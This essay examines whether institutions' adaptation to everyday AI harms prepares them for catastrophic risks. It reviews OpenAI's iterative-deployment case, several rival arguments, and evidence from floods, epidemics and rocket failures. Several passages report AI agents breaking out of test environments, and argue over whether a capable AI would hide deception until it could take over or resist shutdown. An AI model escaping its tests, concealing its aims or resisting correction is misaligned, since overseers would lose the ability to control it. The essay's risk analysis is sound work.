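# Does Adapting to Today's AI Harms Prepare Institutions for Catastrophic AI Risks?

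## The claim that everyday AI problems are practice for catastrophe

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI systems to the public, so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate and defends it as a safety measure. It argues that developers who watch people use and misuse a model can build better safeguards into the next one. It also argues that schools, courts, regulators and governments gain experience from living with today's models while mistakes still do relatively little harm, which should leave them better prepared when mistakes could do more.

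The claim about developers is mostly about engineering inside a few companies. The claim about institutions is a prediction about the rest of society, that coping with AI-written homework and AI-assisted scams will make it better able to cope with an AI-assisted weapon, or with an AI system that its makers cannot switch off. Anyone who makes this prediction has to show transfer, meaning that capacity built by dealing with one kind of hazard helps against another.

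### Two kinds of harm

Present-day harms are those that AI already causes often and on a scale from which society can recover, even if some victims cannot. They include cheating, fraud, misinformation and harm to vulnerable chatbot users. For example, the Washington news station WTOP, in a report on OpenAI's charitable plans, mentions lawsuits that accuse AI chatbots of worsening mental health crises. A family may never get over such a case, but a court can hear it, the company can change the product and a legislature can change the law while the rest of society carries on as usual.

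Catastrophic risks are possible events that cause mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control, chiefly through AI-aided weapons or AI systems acting beyond control. The standard example is a new disease, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, warns that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. The AI Risk Initiative at MIT, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* (2026), counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them.

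Altman draws a similar distinction. In an interview with Politico in October 2026, he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, he meant fraud, misuse and break-ins to computer systems, as distinct from "truly catastrophic" scenarios, above all a significant loss of human control over AI. But the two categories differ in scale and the chance of recovery, so the same kind of misuse can fall into either. Breaking into a shop's computers is a nuisance, while using the same technique against a power grid or a water system could kill people.

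### How OpenAI built the argument

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. Altman now calls that worry "misplaced", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he describes as "one of the most important things we've figured out".

The fullest early statement of this claim is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, was better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the changes, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". By deploying weaker versions first, the company hoped to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It expected society to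 face questions such as what AI systems may do, how to combat bias and how to deal with job displacement. These are real problems, but OpenAI did not explain how working through them would prepare anyone for weapons or runaway systems.

OpenAI qualified its position, writing that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would change its plans significantly. It also wrote that the world's institutions would need "additional capabilities and experience" to be ready for complex decisions about AGI, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages. This last point is a problem for institutions because the extra time a gradual start gives them could run out when they need it most.

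Two years later, OpenAI stated the premise on which the argument depends. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives in a single leap, and all developers can do is rehearse for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it used to hold the first view and now held the second.

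The same document sorts AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent) and societal disruption. Misuse includes phishing and scams, as well as helping malicious actors to do harm "at a new scale". OpenAI wrote that the risks in each category range from already present to speculative, and from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". A shared category is weak evidence that small harms can teach us about large ones, though putting them on the same scale makes this look natural. A scam and an engineered epidemic are both misuse, yet different people would notice them and different agencies would have to respond.

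OpenAI also conceded that insights from earlier models about training and testing are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The caveat seems to apply at least as strongly to schools and courts, because they learn about AI from the outside, with far less information than the developer has. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the present but objected that precautions can stop working when capabilities change abruptly. He argued that the strategy is therefore good only if developers also use it to decide when to stop.

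OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes two schools of thought on whether society can adapt to AI. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so it will spread slowly enough for people to adjust and conventional public policy will work. The second holds that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) will develop and spread at unprecedented speed. If the second is right and society cannot adapt in the normal way, OpenAI wrote, nobody should expect typical regulation to do much either. Developers would instead have to work closely, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI, with the executive branches of several governments and with their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models.

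This largely gives up the practice argument for the cases that matter most. Years of ordinary rule-making for chatbots are good preparation if ordinary rule-making also works on the next hazard. OpenAI answered that an "AI resilience ecosystem" would help in either case. It would be modelled on cybersecurity, with its software, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. The company wrote that cybersecurity did not remove the risks of the internet but reduced them to a level society could live with.

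Altman made resilience one of OpenAI's five principles in April 2026. Resilience here means a society's capacity to keep adapting as new capabilities and harms appear. Altman called it "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". He said society has to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He added that OpenAI must also make the systems themselves safe, and that he expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

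His own examples don't quite fit the word "expansion". He wants "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures" against engineered pathogens, meaning defences that work whatever the germ. He wants developers to counter AI-aided hacking by using the same models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. People have to build both defences deliberately, before the harm and with a specific threat in mind, rather than learn them from living with chatbots. Practice and direct preparation are both reasonable ways to make a society more resilient, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does, and OpenAI's writing tends to conflate them.

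In the autumn of 2026 the emphasis moved again, after OpenAI's AI agents (systems that use tools, software and networks to carry out tasks over many steps) had broken out of test environments. Altman wrote in September that the industry's earlier safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to safe development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026). In October David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, he argued in The Atlantic that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI laboratories should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Robinson was criticising how a company works, but his point also applies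 to how society adapts, since both can learn from failures only if the failures are small enough to recover from.

Then, on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold should depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI has not withdrawn iterative deployment, in which developers release a system, watch it and correct problems. But for the most dangerous step, the company now wants developers to show safeguards first.

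### The Foundation's programme

The money for resilience comes mainly from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that received a 26 percent stake in OpenAI when the company reorganised in 2025. In October of that year, the Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience together, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024.

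Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience work, set out the plan in mid-2026. His *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: resilience against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants and expected to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. In September, OpenAI separately committed $1 billion to cyber-defence tools, training and support for operators of essential services (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

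Zaremba argues for the programme from history. Fire burned cities to the ground before people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity was dangerous at first too, and in the years after Edison opened his power station on Pearl Street in Manhattan, in 1882, it started fires, killed people and frightened the public. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and the National Electrical Code eventually made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch. Zaremba argues that AI is on the same path, with "one critical difference", which is speed. Resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but he says there are only years to build resilience to AI.

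The comparison supports the claim less than it seems to. In both cases, protection came after the damage, some of which was enormous. Societies could learn from a burned city because other cities were still standing. A hydrant is also useful against both small and large fires because they are the same process, which may not be true of small and large AI harms.

Three of Zaremba's four areas directly target hazards that could become catastrophic, and only the work on young people starts from a harm that is already common. This focus on direct preparation counts in the Foundation's favour, but it means the Foundation's spending is not evidence that adapting to everyday harms prepares institutions for catastrophe.

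### The objection

Societal adaptation means reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once it is in use, without changing the AI itself. One objection to the practice argument is that, although a good deal of adaptation is happening, it is aimed at misinformation, cheating and fraud. A teacher who redesigns an exam and a bank that adds a check on suspicious calls have both adapted to AI, but neither change makes it harder to build a biological weapon or could help an operator regain control of an AI system. Those risks remain largely unaddressed, and a society that feels it is coping may not notice.

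OpenAI's own account somewhat supports the objection. The company wrote in November 2025 that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that the gap between how people use AI and what it can do is "immense". If that is right, institutions have been adapting to the uses they see, which lag behind the capabilities that worry OpenAI.

A reasonable reply to this objection is that experience can leave behind more than a fix for one problem. A regulator that hired engineers to investigate a chatbot still employs them when a worse problem arises, and a law that requires AI companies to report incidents can be useful whatever the incident is. The objection is also an empirical claim, and it would be wrong if work on everyday harms had produced staff, powers or habits that help against larger ones.

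### Five parts of capacity

Whether that has happened is hard to judge while "adaptation" is a single lump. An institution's capacity to deal with a hazard has at least five parts:

- Noticing: finding out that something is wrong. Customers complain to a bank about cloned voices; a hospital laboratory spots an unfamiliar infection.
- Expertise: having people who can work out the cause and judge which remedies would help.
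- Legal authority: the power to act on that judgement, for instance to demand documents, fine a company, withdraw a product or halt the training of a model.
- Speed of response: how long it takes to get from noticing to effective action. A lawsuit can take years. An epidemic can double in days.
- Learning afterwards: turning the event into changed rules, designs and habits, so that the next response is better.

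An institution can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, an agency may understand a problem well but have no power over the company causing it, or it may have broad powers but no staff who know when to use them.

There is also no reason to expect the parts to transfer equally well. A power to demand safety documents from an AI developer works the same way whether the concern is a flattering chatbot or a biological weapon, but a bank's fraud line will never detect a disease outbreak. Zaremba's own comparison gives most cause for concern about speed, because institutions that took years to respond to chatbots have not practised responding in days. A true catastrophe may also leave little room for learning afterwards, so for the largest hazards institutions have to learn from smaller harms, other fields, or near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm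 but did not because of luck or safeguards.

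## How a skill learned on one harm could carry over to another

A bank that learns to stop voice-cloning scams gains a particular defence, such as calling customers back before paying out large sums, and some practice at finding and responding to new threats. The defence helps only against crimes that work in much the same way, so the argument that skills carry over to other harms depends mostly on the practice.

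### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adaptation from other ways of reducing harm from AI. It traces that harm through five steps: developers build a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Governments and companies can intervene before each step. Interventions before the first two, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it gradually, affect which capabilities exist and who can get them. Any later intervention is adaptation, because it takes the AI and its spread as given.

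Adaptation can mean avoidance, defence or remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal sends an employee a convincing personal email to get into a company's systems. The company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and by letting only a few people open sensitive files. If a thief gets in anyway, fake documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful.

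Bernardi and colleagues then apply the framework to three larger threats.

| | Election manipulation | Cyberterrorism | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Fake media leave voters with false beliefs | AI helps a small group attack power, health or communication systems | Institutions delegate high-stakes decisions until nobody can oversee them |
| Avoid | Criminalise interference; make account holders prove they are human | Prosecute attackers across borders; detect intruders early | Restrict automation in high-stakes fields until systems prove trustworthy |
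| Defend | Run awareness campaigns; record where images come from | Use AI to find and patch weaknesses; share threat information | Require human approval and audits; protect whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the vote | Keep backup systems and repair plans; compensate victims | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles; share incident reports |

They present these as illustrations and make no claim about how likely the threats are or how well the measures would work. In their loss-of-control case, institutions gradually hand over decisions that AI seems to make better or more cheaply, without anyone intending harm. This differs from the problem of an AI agent that resists its operators, although they note that the gradual version could also end in catastrophe if the AI systems in charge had goals incompatible with human ones.

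Most of the measures in the table are specific to one threat. Recording where a news photograph came from, for example, does not protect a power station. Sharing information about incidents is an exception, since it helps against both cyberterrorism and loss of control. The remedies also become less reliable as the threats get worse. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes, and engineers can restart a power grid, but people may no longer be able to remove an AI system once it has a powerful role.

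The more general part of the framework is a cycle with three steps. A society identifies and assesses a risk, does the same for possible responses, and then implements the best ones and measures whether they work, which restarts the cycle. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep running this cycle. The five parts of institutional capacity fit into it fairly easily. The first two steps need noticing and expertise, legal authority and speed determine whether the third happens in time, and learning afterwards starts the next round.

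An institution that has run the cycle on fraud should run it better on another harm. But each round starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to a specific harm, and work on fraud will not produce one for an engineered virus. Institutions can build a threat model before any harm occurs. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks in anticipation of AI that finds software vulnerabilities.

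Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks may do permanent damage if they go unchecked even briefly, and that fast technical progress makes this more likely. They also worry that readers will take their argument as a reason to relax controls on the models themselves. They see adaptation as a complement to those controls and say it should not give developers free rein to take risks.

### Conditions for transfer

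Whether capacity built on one hazard helps against another depends on shared causes, shared tools, enough time and survivable errors.

Hazards share causes when they involve the same steps. A criminal who steals customer records and a terrorist who shuts down a water plant may both begin with a phishing email and a stolen password, so an investigator who understands one case will recognise much of the other. An engineered disease has far less in common with either attack. Its maker may use the same chatbot as the other attackers, but then needs suppliers and laboratories that a fraud investigator probably knows little about.

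Two hazards share tools when the same measure works against both, even if their causes differ. A hospital's backup generator works whether a hacker or a storm cut the power. Similarly, a company that gives each program access only to the files it needs limits both what a thief can steal and what a misbehaving AI agent can reach. For anything to carry over, the hazards must share causes or tools, but not necessarily both.

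Institutions need enough time to improve before the larger hazard arrives, and past adaptation has often been slow. Jamie Bernardi points out in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* that road deaths rose with the number of cars and began to fall only around 1970, thanks to measures such as seatbelts, crumple zones and speed limits. Slow adaptation matters more if the hazard is growing because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, institutions can get better every year and still fall further behind. The two accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed ways to manage their hazards, but think this history shows that improvement is possible without settling whether safeguards will be adequate in a given case.

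Skills learned on smaller harms have to carry over more completely when the next harm is catastrophic, because a society often can't recover from a catastrophic error and apply the lesson. If a bank's experience with small frauds teaches it only half of what it needs to handle a large one, it can learn the rest from the large one. But what an institution carries over to an irreversible event has to be good enough the first time.

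### A stylised example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an institution faces a new hazard and has a 20% chance of an incident in the first period, whether that is a month or a year. It learns well, so the chance halves each period, to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Assume that each period brings at most one incident and that the periods are independent. The number of incidents it should expect in all is

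0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.4

and its chance of at least one is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …) ≈ 0.35.

If the incident is a $10 million fraud, the expected loss is $4 million, which a large bank can absorb, and the problem almost disappears after a few periods. The same learning leaves a 35% chance of disaster when the incident is irreversible. The average of 0.4 incidents also means little in that case, because nobody would be around to learn from the first one as they would from a fraud.

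Learning faster helps far less than starting with a lower risk. If the chance of an incident fell by three quarters each period instead of by half, the chance of at least one incident would still be about 25%, because the institution faces the first 20% before it has learned anything. If the chance started at 0.5% and halved each period, the total risk would be about 1%. To be useful against an irreversible event, practice on smaller harms therefore has to reduce the risk before the first period begins. In this example, it would have to cut the starting risk by a factor of 40 to bring the total down to about 1%.

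The example is also optimistic because it assumes the hazard stays fixed. Suppose more capable AI doubles the danger each period while the institution's learning halves it. The chance of an incident then stays at 20% per period, and the institution has about a 67% chance of at least one incident within five periods, even though it keeps learning.

### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the strongest case that institutions will have enough time and that their early mistakes will be survivable. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, set out the "normal technology" view that OpenAI later described as one of two schools of thought.

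"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people confuse progress in AI methods with AI's effects on the world, which come only after companies have built products and organisations have changed how they work. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, with 40% of American adults using it in August 2024, but this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

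Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make organisations cautious, and regulators often reinforce that caution.

Slow adoption also means that systems have to perform well on less important tasks first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

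Narayanan and Kapoor also make a strong case for shared tools. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so the main defences have to be email filters, browser protections and limits on access. Security teams developed these against human criminals and can strengthen them against criminals who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defences would protect against misaligned AI. Similarly, they expect existing restrictions on dangerous biological materials and equipment to work against terrorists who use AI. That is reassuring only if the existing restrictions are adequate, and they note a long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

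They recommend a policy of resilience, which for them includes acting before harm occurs. They want governments to protect institutions such as the free press, hire technical experts, build early warning systems and require companies to report adverse events, and they expect these measures to help however AI develops. They also favour making AI widely available, including open models that anyone can download and run. They admit that wide availability could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously.

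They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010 as evidence that institutions can learn from incidents. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash, and regulators introduced new curbs on trading afterward. As a counterexample, they give social media algorithms, which people have blamed for many harms. Regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that the algorithms caused those harms. The cause of a self-driving car crash is relatively easy to establish by comparison. Many chatbot harms look more like the social media case, which suggests that institutions may learn slowly from them even if adoption is gradual.

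This argument assumes that the danger comes mainly from deployment, in which case the slow spread of AI gives everyone time. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project researchers behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one survey it cites found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. More importantly, AI companies can use their own newest models immediately, so the usual brakes on adoption hardly apply to them. The 2026 break-outs from OpenAI's test environments give this objection some force, because an AI system that escapes during testing hasn't gone through the slow process of earning society's trust.

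Narayanan and Kapoor have been fairly clear about what would prove them wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with their critics, they accept that their view will have failed if, within the next decade, anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves recursively. According to the forum discussion *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

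They describe their forecast as the median outcome and leave out military AI altogether. Even if they are right about the most likely future, a government preparing for catastrophe also has to plan for worse ones.

### The argument from the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, argue that slow AI development ends in the same outcome as fast development. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". AI might become dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for years. In either case, they expect AI to keep improving while humans do not, and more and more power to pass to AI systems. Once some group of these systems can take the planet's resources for itself,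 they argue, people can no longer correct their own mistakes.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why experience would not solve this problem. "Before" is the period in which AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins when it could succeed. Researchers can safely test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by giving him mock power over a town. He may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still throw him out, but that is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

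Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the problem is impossible in principle. Engineers sometimes get a new design right on the first try, but only with a strong theory of how it will behave in conditions they can't test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no such theory exists for AI, and that even a very successful one might not be enough. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail for a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light, and the only hints of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

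*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* expresses little faith in warning signs for the same reason, and gives the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its submersible with sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard.

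Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that noticing is useless without the expertise to interpret what one notices. But in the OceanGate case, some people had that expertise. The company's director of marine operations told senior managers in 2018 that the design was unsafe and refused to authorise crewed tests, and the company fired him. Outside experts also wrote to warn the company. They lacked the authority to stop the dives, and a regulator can acquire that authority long before a mature theory exists.

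The argument is about developers' methods for making AI safe, but it extends to anyone who has to control a system that might resist. A regulator may have practised shutting down chatbots many times without learning whether its procedure works on a system with a reason to avoid shutdown and the means to do so. The argument applies much less to weapons. A virus can't recognise a test and behave differently during it, so laboratories and health agencies can test many of their defences in advance. The difficulty with weapons is having enough time to adapt and being able to survive mistakes.

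The argument depends on the gap between Before and After being too wide for lessons to carry over. An alignment researcher disputes this in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researcher expects a long series of models with gradually increasing abilities and responsibilities, so a growing tendency to deceive would cause visible and increasingly large failures well before any system could take over. Humanity might still ignore these failures, but it would have had many chances to respond. The researcher concedes that this reasoning depends on future systems being scaled-up versions of current ones.

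Other participants replied that even with a gradual approach, developers might fix every deception they observe and still miss one in the first model able to act on it. They also argued that a competent system that wanted to take over wouldn't reveal itself early, because that would be a bad strategy. This seems right for a very capable system, but it is less convincing for the weaker models that come before it, which would have to hide the same tendency perfectly while making mistakes on other tasks.

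It is harder to say what would refute Yudkowsky and Soares. A tested theory that correctly predicted how AI systems change as they become more capable would refute them, as would good evidence that people can keep very capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Evidence from today's models carries less weight. When the researcher asked what would change people's minds, one participant named near-zero failure rates on current safety tests, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by modern standards. They added that probably neither would change their overall view. This makes the position hard to test, though that difficulty follows from the claim that the decisive test can't be run safely.

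Both camps in the Asterisk essay think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Both support independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and neither would rely on alignment alone to keep AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects. The *AI 2027* researchers agree for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

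## What floods, epidemics, airlines and rockets show about small incidents and large crises

No AI catastrophe has happened, so we can't learn from AI alone whether institutions that cope with small harms also cope with large ones. Other hazards have a longer history. Rivers flood the same towns repeatedly, new viruses keep appearing, and airlines and rocket builders record most of what goes wrong. Researchers can check whether people who had dealt with a small event did better when a larger one came.

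### Floods and droughts in the same place

The most direct test comes from hydrology. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart, between 1947 and 2019. The researchers rated how damage changed from the first event to the second, on a five-point scale from a large decrease to a large increase. On the same scale, they rated changes in the three drivers of damage, which are hazard (how severe the flood or drought was), exposure (how many people and assets were in its way) and vulnerability (how badly prepared those people were), and in the shortcomings of how the authorities managed the risk.

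Most places learned from the first event. Management improved in 71% of the pairs and vulnerability fell in 80%. The second event did less damage than the first in 20 pairs, and vulnerability had fallen in all 20. For example, a 2007 flood in Jakarta killed 79 people and caused €1.3 billion in direct damage. Indonesia founded a national disaster agency the next year, and officials mapped the flood risk and trained residents to respond. The next flood, in 2013, killed 38 people and caused €0.76 billion in damage.

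But the 2013 flood was also smaller, the kind that Jakarta can expect every 30 years instead of every 50. In ten of the 20 pairs where damage fell, the second event was weaker than the first. In another eight, the two events were about equally severe. These eight pairs are the best evidence of learning because milder weather can't explain the improvement.

The second event was more severe in 18 pairs. Damage rose in 11 of them and fell in two. Kreibich and colleagues call the second event unprecedented in seven of the 18, where it was so much worse that local people had probably never experienced anything like it. Damage rose in six of those seven and fell in none, despite better management.

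In 2014, a storm brought the Swedish city of Malmö rain expected there about once in 135 years. It overwhelmed the sewers and caused about €66 million in damage, compared with €6 million in a milder storm a few years earlier. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam to its water supply and planned restrictions and higher water prices. The next drought lasted four years and reduced the city's reserves to almost nothing.

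Kreibich and colleagues offer two explanations. Engineers design levees, sewers and reservoirs for events up to a certain size, and the structures stop working once an event exceeds that size. Authorities also tend to act after a disaster, and people give too much weight to the kind of event they have lived through. Protection can also increase the damage from a large flood, since a levee encourages people to settle on the floodplain behind it. Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital that has learned to catch an AI system's ordinary errors will probably give the system more work, and will then suffer more harm if it fails in an unexpected way.

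Barcelona and the part of the Danube basin in Germany and Austria were the two places that suffered less from a more severe event. Barcelona's flood damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after about €136 million of construction under a new sewer plan. The Danube's peak flow at one gauge rose from 7,700 cubic metres per second in 2002 to 10,100 in 2013, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Governments had spent about €3.6 billion on flood protection between the two floods. Both places also reorganised their emergency services so that agencies worked together, and greatly improved their warning systems.

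Neither case involved an unprecedented event. In both, the second event was only slightly more severe than the first, and in Barcelona even that is debatable, because 45 millimetres of rain fell over 21 hours in 2018 while 38 millimetres fell in four hours in 1995. Kreibich and colleagues think the same measures might work against unprecedented events if authorities took them in advance, but none of their cases tests this. Their sample is also small, and the ratings rest partly on expert judgement. I still know of no closer analogue to the practice argument than this study, but it supports the argument only for events not much worse than the last one.

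### Epidemics before COVID-19

SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from southern China in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people worldwide, including 299 in Hong Kong. In Taipei, the authorities sealed off a hospital with roughly a thousand staff, patients and visitors inside. The following year, Taiwan set up a central command centre for epidemics and Hong Kong founded its Centre for Health Protection.

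South Korea learned from MERS, a disease related to Covid-19. In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East set off an outbreak of 186 cases and 38 deaths. The virus spread mostly in hospitals, which the government at first refused to name. Afterwards, lawmakers strengthened health officials' powers to trace patients through phone and payment records, and regulators gained a way to approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency.

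These changes helped in 2020. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the first reports of a pneumonia cluster there became public. South Korea authorised its first commercial test about two weeks after its first confirmed case. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths and South Korea about 900, in a population of around 52 million. The earlier outbreaks had improved detection, legal authority and response speed, and the new disease was also caused by a coronavirus, so testing, tracing and isolation worked against it too.

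The 2009 influenza pandemic reached far more countries, but they seem to have learned less from it. It was milder than planners had feared, and critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating the danger. The United States released tens of millions of respirator masks from its national stockpile and never fully replaced them. Britain kept planning mainly for influenza, and the UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

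This contrast is limited evidence. Canada also had a serious SARS outbreak, with 44 deaths, and created a national public health agency in response. It still recorded more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, many of them in care homes. Its early-warning network, which had picked up signs of SARS, issued no formal alert about the new virus. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and recorded 25 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, after closing its borders and locking down early. Being islands helped both New Zealand and Taiwan.

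Hong Kong kept Covid-19 deaths low for two years, then lost about 9,000 people in a few months in early 2022, most of them elderly and many unvaccinated. Its experience with SARS had prepared it to keep a virus out, but not to persuade older people to get vaccinated.

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both went on to have high COVID-19 death tolls. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better.

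Ledesma and colleagues disputed this in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They adjusted for the older populations and more complete death counts that high-scoring countries tend to have, and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths. Some of them had worked on the index, which is a reason for caution, but the adjustments are sensible. The scores probably capture something real about laboratories, plans and staff, but not whether a government will use them in time or whether people will cooperate.

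### Rockets and the value of failure

Rocket launches usually succeed or fail in public, which makes them good for studying how organisations learn. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined whether launch organisations improved more after successes or after failures, by estimating how an organisation's chance of failing on its next launch changed with its past record of each. The data cover 4,663 launch attempts by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik in October 1957 to March 2004 (Winnipeg Agilist, *celebrate failure part 1*, 2012). More than 400 failed.

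The study found that organisations improved after their own and others' failures, but it found no measurable learning from success. A year later, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations also learned more from large failures than from small ones, and little from near misses.

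In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little in response. A few months later, foam from Columbia's fuel tank led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributed the different responses to people considering Atlantis a success and Columbia a failure (*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, University of Colorado Denver, 2010).

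If Madsen and Desai are right, organisations are least likely to learn from small failures. This is a problem for iterative deployment, which depends on learning from them.

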